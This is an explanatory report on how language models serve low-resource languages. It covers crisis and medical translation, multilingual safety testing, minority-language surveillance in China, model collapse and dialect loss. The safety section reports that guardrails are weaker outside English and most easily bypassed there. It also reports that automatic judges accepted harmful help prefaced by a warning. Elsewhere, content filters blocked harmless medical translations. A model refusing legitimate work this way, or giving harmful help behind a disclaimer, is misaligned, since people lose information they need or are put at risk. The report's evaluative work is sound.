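Some of the other scores look wrong. The No Language Left Behind model supposedly scored 5.6 for Latin American Spanish and 45 for Nigerian Fulfulde, a language with far less text. Some scores may therefore be listed under the wrong languages, and the averages are more reliable than the scores for individual languages.

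Ticona and Anastasopoulos also had Llama rate the urgency of 100 invented disaster reports after another small model had translated them into 29 languages. Llama rated a major gas leak in a residential area "critical" in English, "low" in Marathi and "not urgent" in Amharic. An emergency service that sorted messages this way might send help to English speakers first. The experiment cannot show whether the translation or the urgency rating went wrong, and much larger models would probably do better. But aid agencies with little money or unreliable internet access may well choose a small model that runs on their own computers, which is why the researchers tested open models.

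### A medical study that found almost no gap

*Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) reports much more encouraging results for four of the leading models of late 2025: GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2. The models translated 22 documents for patients, about vaccines and cancer, from English into eight languages and back. A program then scored how closely the meaning of each back-translation matched the original, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.952 for the two low-resource languages, Tagalog and Haitian Creole, and 0.948 for Spanish, Chinese, Russian and Vietnamese, a difference that was not statistically significant.

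The choice of languages explains much of the contrast with the crisis study. Tagalog and Haitian Creole make up a tiny share of the web, but each has millions of speakers, and neither is as hard for current systems as Tigrinya. The medical study also tested only translation out of English, so it could not have found a difference between translating into and out of English. Its models were far larger and newer than those in the crisis study.

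The score based on shared words is lower when a correct translation uses different words. The score based on overall meaning can stay high despite a single wrong word, and Anyaegbuna and colleagues concede that theirs could miss "take" becoming "do not take", or an invented dose.

The study's data give another reason for caution. When the researchers translated professional translations back into English, these scored 0.92 to 0.94, no better than the models' average scores of 0.92 to 0.99. The measure probably favors translations that stay close to the English wording, whether or not a patient would find them clear. When compared directly with the professional versions, the models' translations scored significantly lower in low-resource languages (0.837) than in high-resource ones (0.879).

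No bilingual clinician checked the translations. The documents and their professional translations were public, so the models may have been trained on them. The researchers tested for this by shuffling the sentences, which made no significant difference in 83 per cent of the combinations of model and language. But Claude's score for Tagalog fell by 6 per cent, which may mean it had partly memorised those documents.

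Anyaegbuna and colleagues cite a 2024 study of discharge instructions for children, in which ChatGPT and Google Translate made significantly more clinically serious errors in Haitian Creole than in Spanish or Portuguese. Newer models may well do better, but confirming this would require testing them for the same kind of error.

### Commercial systems on the crisis material

Bansal and colleagues help reconcile the two studies because they ran commercial systems on the TICO-19 sentences in May and June 2026. They tested Google Translate, Microsoft Translator, three GPT models and the smaller, cheaper versions of Gemini and Claude. The table shows the best ChrF++ score from any of the seven systems for each of six of the 36 languages.

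| Language | Out of English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Latin American Spanish | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| Swahili | 61.6 | 68.1 |
| Nepali | 56.2 | 74.4 |
| Bengali | 51.4 | 71.9 |
| Amharic | 35.8 | 61.1 |
| Lingala | 65.6 | 52.2 |

The researchers called a translation usable if it scored at least 45 on ChrF++ and 30 on BLEU, a similar measure based on whole words. They looked most closely at the "priority" languages, which the charity Translators without Borders had chosen because of requests during the pandemic or their importance to aid agencies. About half of these had a usable system for translating into English, but only Khmer and Lingala had one for translating from English.

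Even the Lingala result is doubtful. Microsoft's system scored almost 20 points higher than the next-best system on TICO-19, but that test has been public since 2020, so the system may have been trained on its sentences.

Tagalog had usable systems in both directions, which agrees with the medical study. Eritrean Tigrinya, Dinka, Kanuri, Kinyarwanda and Nigerian Fulfulde had none in either direction. So a leading system can translate a vaccine leaflet well into one low-resource language but be unfit to translate a public health warning into another.

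The shortage is worst where epidemics are most common. Biological disasters, mainly epidemics, made up 32 per cent of Africa's natural disasters between 1995 and 2022, compared with under 11 per cent worldwide. Among the African languages in the test, only Swahili, Lingala and Arabic were usable in both directions.

The thresholds are rules of thumb, which the researchers checked against a small number of human ratings. Companies have also released stronger models since June, so some languages that scored just below a threshold may now be above it. But new versions are not always better. Google's ChrF++ score for translation from Somali into English fell from 58 in 2023 to 37 in 2025, then recovered to 59 in 2026.

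### An arrest over a greeting

A mistranslation can also lead to someone's arrest. In October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian building worker in the West Bank over a Facebook post, the newspaper Haaretz reported at the time. The post showed him beside a bulldozer, with an Arabic caption meaning "good morning" that Facebook's software had translated into Hebrew as "attack them". No Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest, and the police released him after several hours.

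Translation has improved enormously since then, and Arabic has never lacked text. The case is still relevant because the police treated a machine's output as evidence in a country where they could easily have found somebody to read two words of Arabic. An officer or an asylum official would find it harder to check a translation from a language with few speakers and no qualified interpreter nearby, and might be more tempted to skip the check.

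### Safeguards outside English

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters that block harmful text. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, states that developers rarely do this safety training outside English, and then only in a few large languages. Most multilingual safety tests cover 10 to 20 languages. When a safeguard fails in another language, it may be unclear whether the model or the filter failed, so the brief recommends testing the two separately.

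*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a test run by government institutes from eight countries and the European Union. They gave two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, prompts in ten languages, including Kiswahili (Swahili), Telugu, Farsi and Malay. People who knew each language judged whether the answers were acceptable, meaning relevant and not helping to cause harm.

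On average, 85 per cent of one model's answers and 74 per cent of the other's were acceptable. Results outside English were generally a little worse, but within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English ones. Protection was weakest against deliberate attempts to bypass the safeguards, especially outside English.

However, both models protected people's private information less well in English than in other languages. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* that 22 of 61 versions of commercial models were less safe in English than in low-resource languages. Differences between models can also be larger than differences between languages. In Kiswahili, the two models' results differed by as much as 31 percentage points in one category.

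A model may also appear safe in a language because it can hardly use that language. One Telugu prompt asked whether a man in Yokohama was somebody's biological parent. The model replied with almost meaningless Telugu, then said in English that the actress Reese Witherspoon lives in Reykjavik. The answer revealed nothing about the man, but it would be odd to count it as a success. The testers added a separate "not applicable" label for cases like this.

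Vij and colleagues also checked whether a language model could replace the human judges. The model disagreed with them more than 5 per cent of the time in six of the ten languages, including about 19 per cent in Japanese and 15 per cent in Telugu. In the most common kind of disagreement, the model accepted an answer that began with a warning but then gave harmful help. This is a serious problem for small languages, where a developer may have no human judges and be tempted to rely on automatic ones.

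Translating an English test is not enough either. The Canadian team, which handled Cantonese, had to correct the machine-translated prompts heavily because the software kept producing Mandarin. Some prompts also made no sense under another country's laws. One was a request for help breaching the copyright in a T. S. Eliot poem, but the copyright had already expired in Canada.

The test covered two fairly small models from 2024, with one run per language and few judges for most languages, so it provides little evidence about today's best models or about languages with a few thousand speakers. But if a gap exists even in languages as widely spoken as Japanese and Korean, developers have no grounds for assuming that safeguards work in Quechua.

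### When moderators cannot read the language

Social media companies had similar problems before they used language models. In 2018, Reuters reported that Facebook had only two Burmese speakers reviewing posts in early 2015, when millions of people in Myanmar were joining the site. Facebook's software translated one post calling for the killing of Rohingya, a persecuted Muslim minority, as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar". A moderator who relied on that translation would have left the post up. United Nations investigators later described Facebook as a useful instrument for people spreading hatred in Myanmar.

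Bansal and colleagues found Burmese translation usable in both directions, so software today could give a moderator a much better idea of what such a post means. The moderator would still need to know local insults, nicknames and current events to recognise a threat.

Filters can also block harmless text. Some pandemic translations by the GPT models wrongly triggered OpenAI's content filters, and two of Kimi K2's medical translations failed for a similar reason, probably because they mentioned parts of the body or disease. Fewer than 1 per cent of the medical translations failed this way, but readers who need a blocked translation go without it. Documents about reproductive cancers or sexually transmitted infections may be especially likely to trigger a filter.

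The best remedy is to have native speakers write and judge the tests. In February 2026, AI companies signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, which recognise the need for evaluations in under-represented languages. The Frontier Model Forum proposes full testing for a group of priority languages, basic testing for more, and a minimum standard with some research funding for low-resource languages. This tiered approach is realistic because nobody can fully test 7,000 languages, but it means that speakers of small languages will get the least protection. Developers should say so when they add a language.

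### Monitoring a language that the censors could not read

A program that helps people use their language can also help the police read what they write. Because models tend to be better at interpreting text in these languages than at generating it, a government may get a working monitoring system before speakers get a good chatbot.

The best-documented example comes from China. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, explains that Chinese censorship systems mainly use models trained on Chinese. Commercial models, including DeepSeek's, handle Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean poorly because companies have little to gain from such small markets. Millions of people have therefore been able to post in languages that the automatic filters cannot process, but the state is now funding models that can process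 them.

In 2023, the Ministry of Education set up a laboratory for this work at Minzu University of China in Beijing. According to its website, the laboratory builds language models in all four languages and gathers posts from minority regions, including pictures, emoticons and videos. It aims to create a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that would detect topics, follow trends, analyse feelings and give early warnings. The laboratory says it has also assembled large collections of knowledge about more than ten minority languages and shares language data with six regional universities. Similar collections could support dictionaries, lessons or an archive.

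In 2019 and 2020, a Chinese state translation bureau developed speech recognition and translation for seven minority languages. Chen Gaihu, a deputy director of the State Ethnic Affairs Commission, said the technology "built bridges for communication and mutual learning among different ethnic cultures". The laboratory defends monitoring as a way to stop people spreading false information that could lead to serious incidents. In a news story carried by the US broadcaster KION, an expert named Xiao accepted that Chinese surveillance technology can help prevent crime but said the authorities also use it for political persecution.

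A Tibetan speaker may benefit from speech recognition on a phone while the state uses similar software to search for critics. China announced a Tibetan language model in November 2025, according to Tibetan Review's *China developing AI surveillance systems in minority languages* (2025). The model's existence alone does not show which use will matter more. But a system for spotting threats to "ethnic unity" can find peaceful criticism as easily as false rumours, and the state decides how to classify what it finds.

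The monitoring may also reach people abroad. The laboratory's plans cover minority regions in China and the countries of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of foreign investment and infrastructure. More than a million Uyghur speakers live in Central Asia and Turkey, and Tibetan-speaking communities live in India and Nepal. An interview in Global Issues, *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026), describes the expansion as a way of monitoring Uyghurs and Tibetans in exile.

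Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is incomplete because China restricts information. They show that the state funds this research and wants to use it for monitoring, and they say some systems are already in testing. They do not show how accurate the systems are or identify anyone the police arrested because of one. The Human Rights Foundation, a campaigning group, paid for the report, but the report's most important claims come from the laboratory's own published aims. The OECD entry *China's AI-Driven Censorship and Surveillance Target Human Rights* (2025) classes the monitoring as a harm already happening, but it relies on press reports and so adds little independent evidence.

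Inaccurate monitoring could be as dangerous as accurate monitoring. A system that mistranslates Uyghur as badly as Facebook once mistranslated Arabic could mark innocent people as suspects, and they might never learn why. Officers who cannot read Uyghur may not notice the error.

Foreign developers cannot prevent China from monitoring Uyghur and Tibetan speakers simply by leaving these languages out of their models, since China can pay for its own. Speakers would lose a useful tool and gain little protection. But where a government wants to monitor a minority and lacks the money or expertise to build a model, an openly released speech recogniser could let it search thousands of hours of intercepted calls. Before releasing one, a developer should ask people from the community, including those in exile who can speak more freely, how the authorities might use it.

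Design choices can give some protection to private messages and community recordings, though not to what people post publicly. Translation or dictation software that runs entirely on a phone does not send private messages to a company that a government could force to hand them over. Communities can also keep control of their recordings, to prevent police from using an archive made for grandchildren as training data.

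### When a person still has to translate

Refusing to use imperfect translation can also do harm. The United States has 27.3 million residents who prefer a language other than English, and professional translation is expensive and often arrives too late. Anyaegbuna and colleagues cite research showing that medical errors are more likely to injure patients with limited English than other patients. They also cite a survey in which 57 per cent of US doctors were using AI translation or planned to adopt it within a year. If a hospital bans the software, doctors may use it on their own phones, or patients may get no written information in their language.

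US rules under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act require a qualified human translator to review machine translations of critical medical documents. In urgent cases, staff may use the translation first and have it checked as soon as possible. Anyaegbuna and colleagues are right to worry that the general requirement may deny information to speakers of languages with few qualified translators, and right to say that their data cannot justify relaxing it. The urgent procedure is a sensible compromise for a leaflet, because the patient gets it immediately and a translator can still correct it.

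Whether to wait for a human interpreter should depend on how badly a mistranslation could hurt someone and whether anyone would notice it in time. A visitor sent to the wrong floor can ask again, but an operation that a patient agreed to because of a mistranslation cannot be undone. Consent to treatment, medication doses, police interviews and asylum hearings need a qualified interpreter, even in languages that machines translate well. Officials should also record the original speech in hearings and interviews so that a lawyer can later check what the person said.

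After a flood, machine translation into English could help relief workers find likely calls for help among thousands of messages. A speaker of the language should check a sample of the messages the system ranked as unimportant, given how Llama treated the gas leak. Translating instructions from English is riskier, because the people who wrote them usually cannot tell whether the translation is wrong. Ticona and Anastasopoulos consider human translators essential for safe crisis communication in Tigrinya and Sorani Kurdish, and Bansal and colleagues' results support this view for Tigrinya.

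Agencies can find those translators before a disaster. Warnings about contaminated water, evacuation routes and symptoms are much the same each time, so people can translate them in advance, test them with speakers and record them for those who do not read. Only names, places and times then need to be added when a warning is issued.

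## How models can distort a language and the people who speak it

A mistranslated dose or warning can quickly harm the people who act on it. Other mistakes stay on the web, where later models learn from them and schoolchildren copy them. Even a model that makes few mistakes may favour one dialect over the others, or describe the language's speakers the way outsiders do.

### Bad text that trains the next model

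Someone who speaks no Greenlandic can use a weak translation system to turn an English article into something that looks like Greenlandic, then post it on Wikipedia. A developer collects the page to train the next model, which learns the page's mistakes. Chang hypothesized a similar cycle for Hakka. The danger is greatest where Wikipedia supplies much of the available text. In *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025), an investigation for MIT Technology Review, Jacob Judah cites research that found Wikipedia was the only easily accessible source of online text for 27 languages.

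Kenneth Wehr, who took over the Greenlandic Wikipedia, told Judah that he began by deleting almost everything, because people who did not speak the language had written nearly all of it. In September 2025, Wikipedia's Language Committee agreed to close the edition. In its decision, reproduced in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, the committee explained that only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades and that most articles were short or unintelligible. Machine translation had "frequently produced nonsense that could misrepresent the language", and the only active administrator had to find and delete it.

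Judah found similar problems elsewhere. Volunteers on four African-language editions estimated that 40 to 60 per cent of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. His audit of the edition in Inuktitut, a Canadian relative of Greenlandic, suggested that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than a few sentences contained some machine-translated text. The volunteers may notice bad articles more than good ones, which could make their estimates too high. The estimates give a rough indication of how much doubtful text a new model might learn from, but they don't measure how much worse the model would become.

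Machine translation was also not the original problem in Greenland. The committee mentions a seemingly negative attitude there to the Greenlandic Wikipedia. Eurac Research's *Greenland* treats the edition as one example of how Greenlandic is pushed aside. Greenlanders often study in Denmark, where universities work in Danish and English, and public authorities often write legal documents in Danish. A dozen regular Greenlandic editors could have corrected machine drafts, as editors of larger Wikipedias do when they add useful articles using translation.

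Larger Wikipedia editions also get bad machine translations, but they have editors who can respond. Holwerda (2026), in *"AI" translations are ruining Wikipedia*, quotes a report by the news site 404 Media that editors restricted some paid translators after finding that AI had added errors to their articles.

### Why rare words go first

Model collapse can happen when developers train models on the output of earlier models. Later models become less accurate or less varied, and they tend to lose what was rare in the original text.

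Suppose a model writes 10,000 words, and the next model learns only from those. A word that people use once in every 1,000 words will almost certainly appear, but one they use once in every 10,000 has a 37 per cent chance of being absent, even if the first model uses it as often as people do. If it is absent, the second model cannot learn it, and neither can any model trained only on the second one's output. The missing words might be plant names or unusual verb forms.

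Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* that low-resource languages will suffer first and most. These languages already make up little of a multilingual model's data, and machine-written text can easily outnumber the small amount written by people. Replacing the lost quality could also be too expensive for a community that has to pay for each new sentence. Using an earlier theoretical model, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues calculate that reducing a model's error tenfold would require increasing its data from 1,000 examples to 10,000 if people had written all of it, but to 100,000 if machines had written a tenth.

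The experiment by Jarvis and colleagues adds little support for their argument. They measured how well GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, predicted sentences in several languages, and how this changed after they added sentences that the model had generated. They report that the change was largest for low-resource languages, but the two worst-affected languages were Swedish and Polish, which have plenty of text. The paper also gives the number of generated sentences as both 2,000 and 5,000. Jarvis and colleagues call the result preliminary.

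Some evidence also goes against the more alarming predictions. Models collapse most severely when researchers replace all the human text with machine text in each round of training. Developers usually add new text to what they already have, and some studies find that models then stabilise. People also ask models for particular languages, so a language need not vanish from a model's output just because the model would rarely produce it unprompted.

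Jarvis and colleagues accept that models may stabilise if they have enough human text, but reply that many small languages have too little. This is a good reason for concern, though most of the experiments they cite used theoretical models, tightly controlled data or large languages. Researchers still need to measure how quickly a model of a language like Greenlandic gets worse, and how much human text would prevent it.

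### When people write slowly

The share of machine-written text can grow quickly in a language with few writers. Suppose a language has 1,000 web pages, all written by people. Each year, people add 50 pages and machines add 500. The table shows the percentage of pages written by machines, and how that percentage changes if editors remove bad pages or people write more.

| What happens each year | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
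|---|---|---|---|
| People add 50 pages and machines add 500 | 32% | 67% | 77% |
| The same, but editors delete four-fifths of the machine pages | 9% | 29% | 40% |
| People add 250 pages and machines add 500 | 29% | 53% | 59% |
| People add 250 pages, and editors delete four-fifths of the machine pages | 7% | 18% | 22% |

By comparison, if a large language started with a million pages, and people and machines each added 50,000 a year, machines would have produced 25 per cent of the pages after ten years.

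In this example, deletion helps more than a fivefold increase in human writing. It requires checking about ten pages a week, which one committed speaker could do. Greenlandic shows the risk of relying on one person, because it has nobody ready to take over if that person gives up.

It is uncertain whether small languages will have so much machine text. Jarvis and colleagues suggest that the amount of machine text will depend mainly on how many people live in a place, because generating text is cheap, while the amount of human writing will depend on money and education. If so, poorer communities will have a higher share of machine text. But people may generate very little text in a language they mostly speak rather than write.

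The share also overstates the problem if people have corrected the machine's drafts. Even uncorrected machine translation can be useful in training. In back-translation, for example, people wrote the small-language side of each sentence pair, and only the other side is machine-translated. Developers can do this safely only if they know which text people wrote, so websites could help by labelling machine translations.

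Filtering out unlabelled machine text is harder. Many detectors check how predictable a text is to a language model, because models tend to produce likely words. But if the detector's model handles Greenlandic poorly, good Greenlandic and machine-made nonsense may both look unpredictable. Filters can also remove text worth keeping. Jarvis and colleagues mention a large English collection whose makers discarded any text containing one of about 400 "bad" words. This removed some abuse, but also writing in which minorities had reclaimed an insult.

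Choosing good sources may work better than cleaning up bad ones. In *NE-BERT*, Nyalang (2026) trained a small model for nine languages of Northeast India, mostly on government documents, news archives, and school and cultural texts. The computing cost $7.31, although collecting the text must have cost much more. In Khasi, Mizo and Nagamese, the model identified the part of speech correctly for 73 to 88 per cent of words, which was 5 to 15 percentage points better than the best older model. The result suggests that a small, carefully chosen collection can be useful, although the Khasi and Mizo tests had only about 50 sentences each. This kind of model analyses text but does not write it, so the result doesn't show that such a collection would be enough for a chatbot.

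### When one dialect crowds out another

A model can also narrow a language without making any errors. Suppose 70 per cent of the text in a language uses one dialect's word for "child", and 30 per cent uses another's. A model that always chose the likeliest word would never use the second. Developers usually allow some variation, but often adjust the model to favour likely words. One setting squares each probability and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

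0.7² ÷ (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.49 ÷ 0.58 = 0.84

The model now uses the more common word 84 per cent of the time. A second model trained only on the first one's output and run with the same setting would use it 97 per cent of the time, and a third trained on the second's output would use it 99.9 per cent of the time. Including human text in each model's training data keeps the rarer word from disappearing. If half of that data always came from people who used the words in the original proportions, the rarer word would settle at about 17 per cent of uses in the training data, little more than half its original share.

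Developers can set a model to choose less likely words more often, but *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), a research review, cites evidence that this is not enough to restore lost variety. A model also cannot use a dialect that is missing from its training data. For many of the languages in Meta's translation system, the dominant variety in the data is probably the one the Bible's translators chose.

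Whether this affects speakers depends on how far they follow the model. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, describe this mathematically. In the simplest version, everyone uses the same unchanging assistant, and each person's writing gradually approaches a mixture:

long-run style = (1 − λ) × the person's preferred style + λ × the model's style

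Here λ (lambda) is the pressure to conform, from 0 for none to 1 for complete conformity. In a hypothetical language, eastern speakers always use a certain verb ending, western speakers never do, and the model uses it 10 per cent of the time. If λ is 0.5 for everyone, eastern speakers end up using the ending 55 per cent of the time and western speakers 5 per cent. The difference between the dialects falls from 100 percentage points to 50.

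Retraining the model on what people now write would not necessarily help. If both groups contributed equally, the model would eventually use the ending 50 per cent of the time, while eastern speakers would use it 75 per cent of the time and western speakers 25 per cent. Eastern speakers would keep more of their dialect, but the difference between the groups would still be 50 points, because western speakers would have moved towards the middle too.

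An assistant that adapts to each person can preserve more variety, but it would need examples of that person's writing, and many speakers of small languages write very little. Thejaswi and colleagues also point out that people may conform more than is good for the community, because a writer who uses the standard form gains by being easy to understand, while everybody shares the loss of variety. Their results come from mathematics and simulations, so they show what could happen under certain assumptions. Using them to predict the future of a particular dialect would require first measuring how much its speakers conform.

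### What happens to people's writing

The evidence from actual writing comes mainly from English. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) analysed over 880,000 texts, tracking from 2018 onward how much Reddit stories, local American news and summaries of computer science papers varied in complexity. After ChatGPT was released in November 2022, all three kinds of writing became more alike over time.

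The timing alone does not prove that AI was responsible. The scientific summaries were already becoming more alike before ChatGPT was released. Increases in machine-written text predicted later falls in variety for the summaries and the Reddit stories, but not for the news. The Reddit result relies on a complicated statistical test with only 83 months of data.

An experiment by Sourati and colleagues gives better evidence of what the software does. They had three older models, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3, rewrite 1,000 stories and 1,000 scientific summaries written before ChatGPT. They report that this reduced variation in complexity by 21 to 50 per cent, though there were exceptions. For example, variation rose by about 23 per cent when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the scientific summaries.

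Rewriting also removed clues about the writers. Programs that guessed traits such as age, gender and politics from a text became about six percentage points less accurate on average. For age group, their score fell from 0.35 to 0.26, barely above the 0.24 they would get by chance. The programs more often attributed the rewritten texts to older people, men and Democrats. The study did not test dialect, but rewriting might also remove dialect features that show which village a writer comes from.

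Sourati and colleagues found that the rewritten texts kept most of their meaning, according to an automatic measure of similarity. By contrast, *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that models change what people mean to say. People who relied heavily on a model produced nearly 70 per cent more essays that took no side on the question. The findings may differ because polishing a finished text leaves less room to change its argument than helping to write one. An automatic measure can also miss a small change that reverses a writer's opinion.

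Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and to write an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Some participants got suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o as they typed. The model often suggested pizza or sushi as the food and Christmas as the festival.

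The model's suggestions made Indian participants write more like Americans. They changed the topics people chose and how people described things, so some Indians explained their own food and festivals as if to a foreigner. About 53 per cent of the Indians' text came from the suggestions, compared with 42 per cent of the Americans'.

Other parts of the study are less convincing. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that Americans gained more efficiency, but this is true only per accepted suggestion. Indians finished 35 per cent faster with the suggestions and Americans 30 per cent faster, a difference that was not statistically significant. Indians edited suggestions in slightly more tasks, 63.5 per cent compared with 59.4 per cent. The researchers call this difference significant, but it is small enough to be chance, and they treated 100 random resamples of the same essays as separate evidence.

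The model switched to Indian suggestions when the writer had already mentioned something Indian. A writer who begins with Diwali may therefore get sensible help, but one who has not yet chosen a topic sees the American suggestion first.

Neither Sourati and colleagues nor Agarwal and colleagues tested an endangered language. The effect could be stronger in one, because a learner with few books and few fluent neighbours has little to compare the model's output with. It could also be weaker, because fluent speakers may reject clumsy suggestions, and a writing assistant has few chances to influence people who mostly speak their language rather than write it.

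### The case for a standard

Some narrowing may be worth accepting. Schools, churches and broadcasters standardised languages long before computers did. A teacher with 20 pupils cannot easily use five textbooks with five spellings. Thejaswi and colleagues agree that shared conventions can make writing clearer and reduce errors. A common written form can also let speakers of different dialects read each other's work, and it gives a small language more text for search and speech recognition.

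A standard does less damage if speakers choose it and know when they are using it. A language council can debate which spelling to adopt, explain that other forms are still correct, and change its mind. A model tends to produce the form that appears most often in its training text, and a learner may not realise there was a choice. As the Kunwinjku example showed, even an official spelling can make people ashamed of how they write.

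Developers could reduce the conflict by labelling dialects in the training data and letting people choose between them. A school could then teach one written form while the speech recogniser worked with everyone's pronunciation. Where there is too little text to offer a choice, developers should at least state which variety the software writes and keep it from marking the others as mistakes.

### How models portray a people

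A model that writes grammatically can still describe a community unfairly. The Atlantic's *The AI Revolution Is Crushing Thousands of Languages* (2024) reports that a popular AI model called Fon "a fictional language", although millions of people in Benin and neighbouring countries speak it. Bonaventure Dossou, whose mother speaks Fon, told the magazine about the answer. That mistake is easy to recognise, and newer models are less likely to make it, but a misleading account of a people's history is harder to notice.

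*Whose Knowledge Counts?* (Zhao, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatGPT's answer to a question about Captain James Cook's relationship with the Hawaiian islands. According to the answer, people at first welcomed Cook, tensions grew, and his visit ended tragically with his death in 1779. The answer left out that Cook had tried to kidnap Kalaniʻōpuʻu, the ruling chief of the island of Hawaiʻi, and that his crew brought diseases that killed thousands of Hawaiians. These omissions could give a pupil the wrong idea of why Cook died, even though each sentence in the answer is accurate.

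Models learn much of what they know about small communities from outsiders' writing, so adding a community's language does not by itself correct what a model says about its people. A model could repeat an outsider's account of Captain Cook's death in perfect Hawaiian, and some readers might trust it more because it is in their own language.

Models may also invent more when they have less data. Jarvis and colleagues cite research showing that models make up more facts about minority groups and produce seemingly arbitrary text about marginalised ones. A false custom or proverb can sound plausible to an outsider. Models can also invent words, as Boyer saw ChatGPT do in Anishinaabemowin. Learners of a small language may have no other place to check a strange word, unlike learners of Spanish.

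Model errors in Hawaiian matter particularly to schools in Hawaiʻi, which the state has required to teach Hawaiian language and culture since 1987. Twenty-two public schools offer programmes taught in Hawaiian. Teachers are also adopting AI quickly. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier research in which models mistranslated *moʻolelo*, traditional stories that carry moral lessons, and left out the *ʻokina*, a letter that marks a catch in the throat and can change a word's meaning. Without it, *koʻu* ("my") becomes *kou* ("your").

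In four workshops, Zhao and colleagues asked 22 public school educators on Oʻahu to design tools for checking AI answers. The educators wanted to see where an answer came from, whether it gave a Western account or a Native Hawaiian one, and which parts might be wrong. They wanted more than a list of websites. They wanted to trace what they called the genealogy of the knowledge, and genealogy is central to Hawaiian culture. For a *moʻolelo*, for example, they might want to know who told it and who taught it to that person.

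The study is good evidence of what these educators want, but it did not measure how often models misrepresent Hawaiʻi or whether a finished tool would help pupils. Zhao and colleagues say the problems and designs they describe may not apply elsewhere. Their proposal could also add work for teachers who already lack the time to check AI answers, so the researchers recommend that communities check models together. One family or teacher could then report a bad account of Cook, knowledgeable people could correct it, and every school could use the correction.

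Some of the textbooks and websites that pupils would otherwise use also praise Cook, so a fair comparison would include them. A model has the advantage that pupils can ask it for a Native Hawaiian account, but they have to know that such an account exists. Teachers could have pupils compare the model's answer with what local elders and historians say.

### Signs of lasting change

If online writing has become less varied, machines may be writing more of it, or people may have started to write like machines. Only the second would be a change in people's own language. Morteza Dehghani, who oversaw the study by Sourati and colleagues, told Axios (*AI is changing how we write and speak*, 2026) that even people who do not use AI "start writing more like LLMs". To check this, researchers would need writing done without a machine, such as handwritten exam essays from before and after 2022.

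To find out whether models are changing a small language, it would be better to study speech. Researchers could first list words and constructions that models use but speakers historically have not, such as an invented word for "computer" or a sentence pattern copied from English. They would then record children talking to each other. If children in different villages used the same invented word, and their parents had never heard it, a model would be the most likely source. Old recordings would help confirm that the word was new.

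Loss of dialect is harder to trace to language models, because school and television already push young people towards the standard language. Researchers could randomly assign half the learners in a region to an assistant that uses the local dialect and half to one that uses the standard. After a year, they would take both assistants away and record the learners in ordinary conversation, then record them again six months later. If the learners who had used the standard-language assistant still used fewer local words than the others, the assistant would have changed how they speak, at least for a while.

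A change would be more serious if it reached people who had never used the software. Linguists could check for this by recording the learners' younger siblings and, years later, their children. If those children grew up saying the invented word at home, it would have become part of the language, and some speakers might by then consider it good Greenlandic.

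## Dependence on outside developers

When a model outputs a made-up word in a small language, speakers can correct the error only if they control the model or can persuade the company that does. Most communities, and most countries, rely on outsiders for some part of their language technology. The risk depends on what the outsider controls and how easily someone else could provide it instead.

### What an outside developer can control

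Suppose a school that teaches in a small language uses a company's dictation program. The company may hold the recordings it used to train the program, own the model, set the price and terms, and decide which mistakes to fix. It can also end the service. A community can control some of these things without controlling the others. It might keep its recordings but rent the model, or own a model that only the company's engineers know how to repair.

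The recordings are the most important thing to keep, because they can't be replaced once the elders who were recorded have died. A community that loses a model can probably get another, since models become cheaper and better every year.

### Two models withdrawn in one evening

A foreign government can also cut off a service. On 12 June 2026, the United States ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using its two most advanced models. The government's apparent concern, that users could bypass one model's safeguards, had nothing to do with languages. Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied, which required it to disable both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that access returned on 1 July, after the government relaxed the controls.

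Foreign customers still cannot easily tell when this might happen again. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, noted in October that the administration had not published its framework for advanced models, so it was unclear which models it covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing them with foreign governments. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), an unnamed industry source predicted that customers abroad would find it harder to commit to buying American AI.

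The suspension lasted less than three weeks, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. An English speaker could have switched to another company's model with little trouble, but speakers of a small language may have no good second choice. In Skorobogat and colleagues' tests on languages such as Quechua and Hausa, one model performed far better than the rest. A clinic that relied on that model could get far fewer usable translations if it switched.

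### Te Hiku Media builds its own

Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster that released its own speech recognition in 2021, has tried to keep as much as possible under Māori control. It belongs to five tribes in the far north of New Zealand. Global video and audio platforms require users to sign over certain rights, so Te Hiku built its own platform. The platform holds about 1,000 hours of native speech, some of it from speakers born in the late 19th century, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. About 20 Māori radio stations also use the platform.

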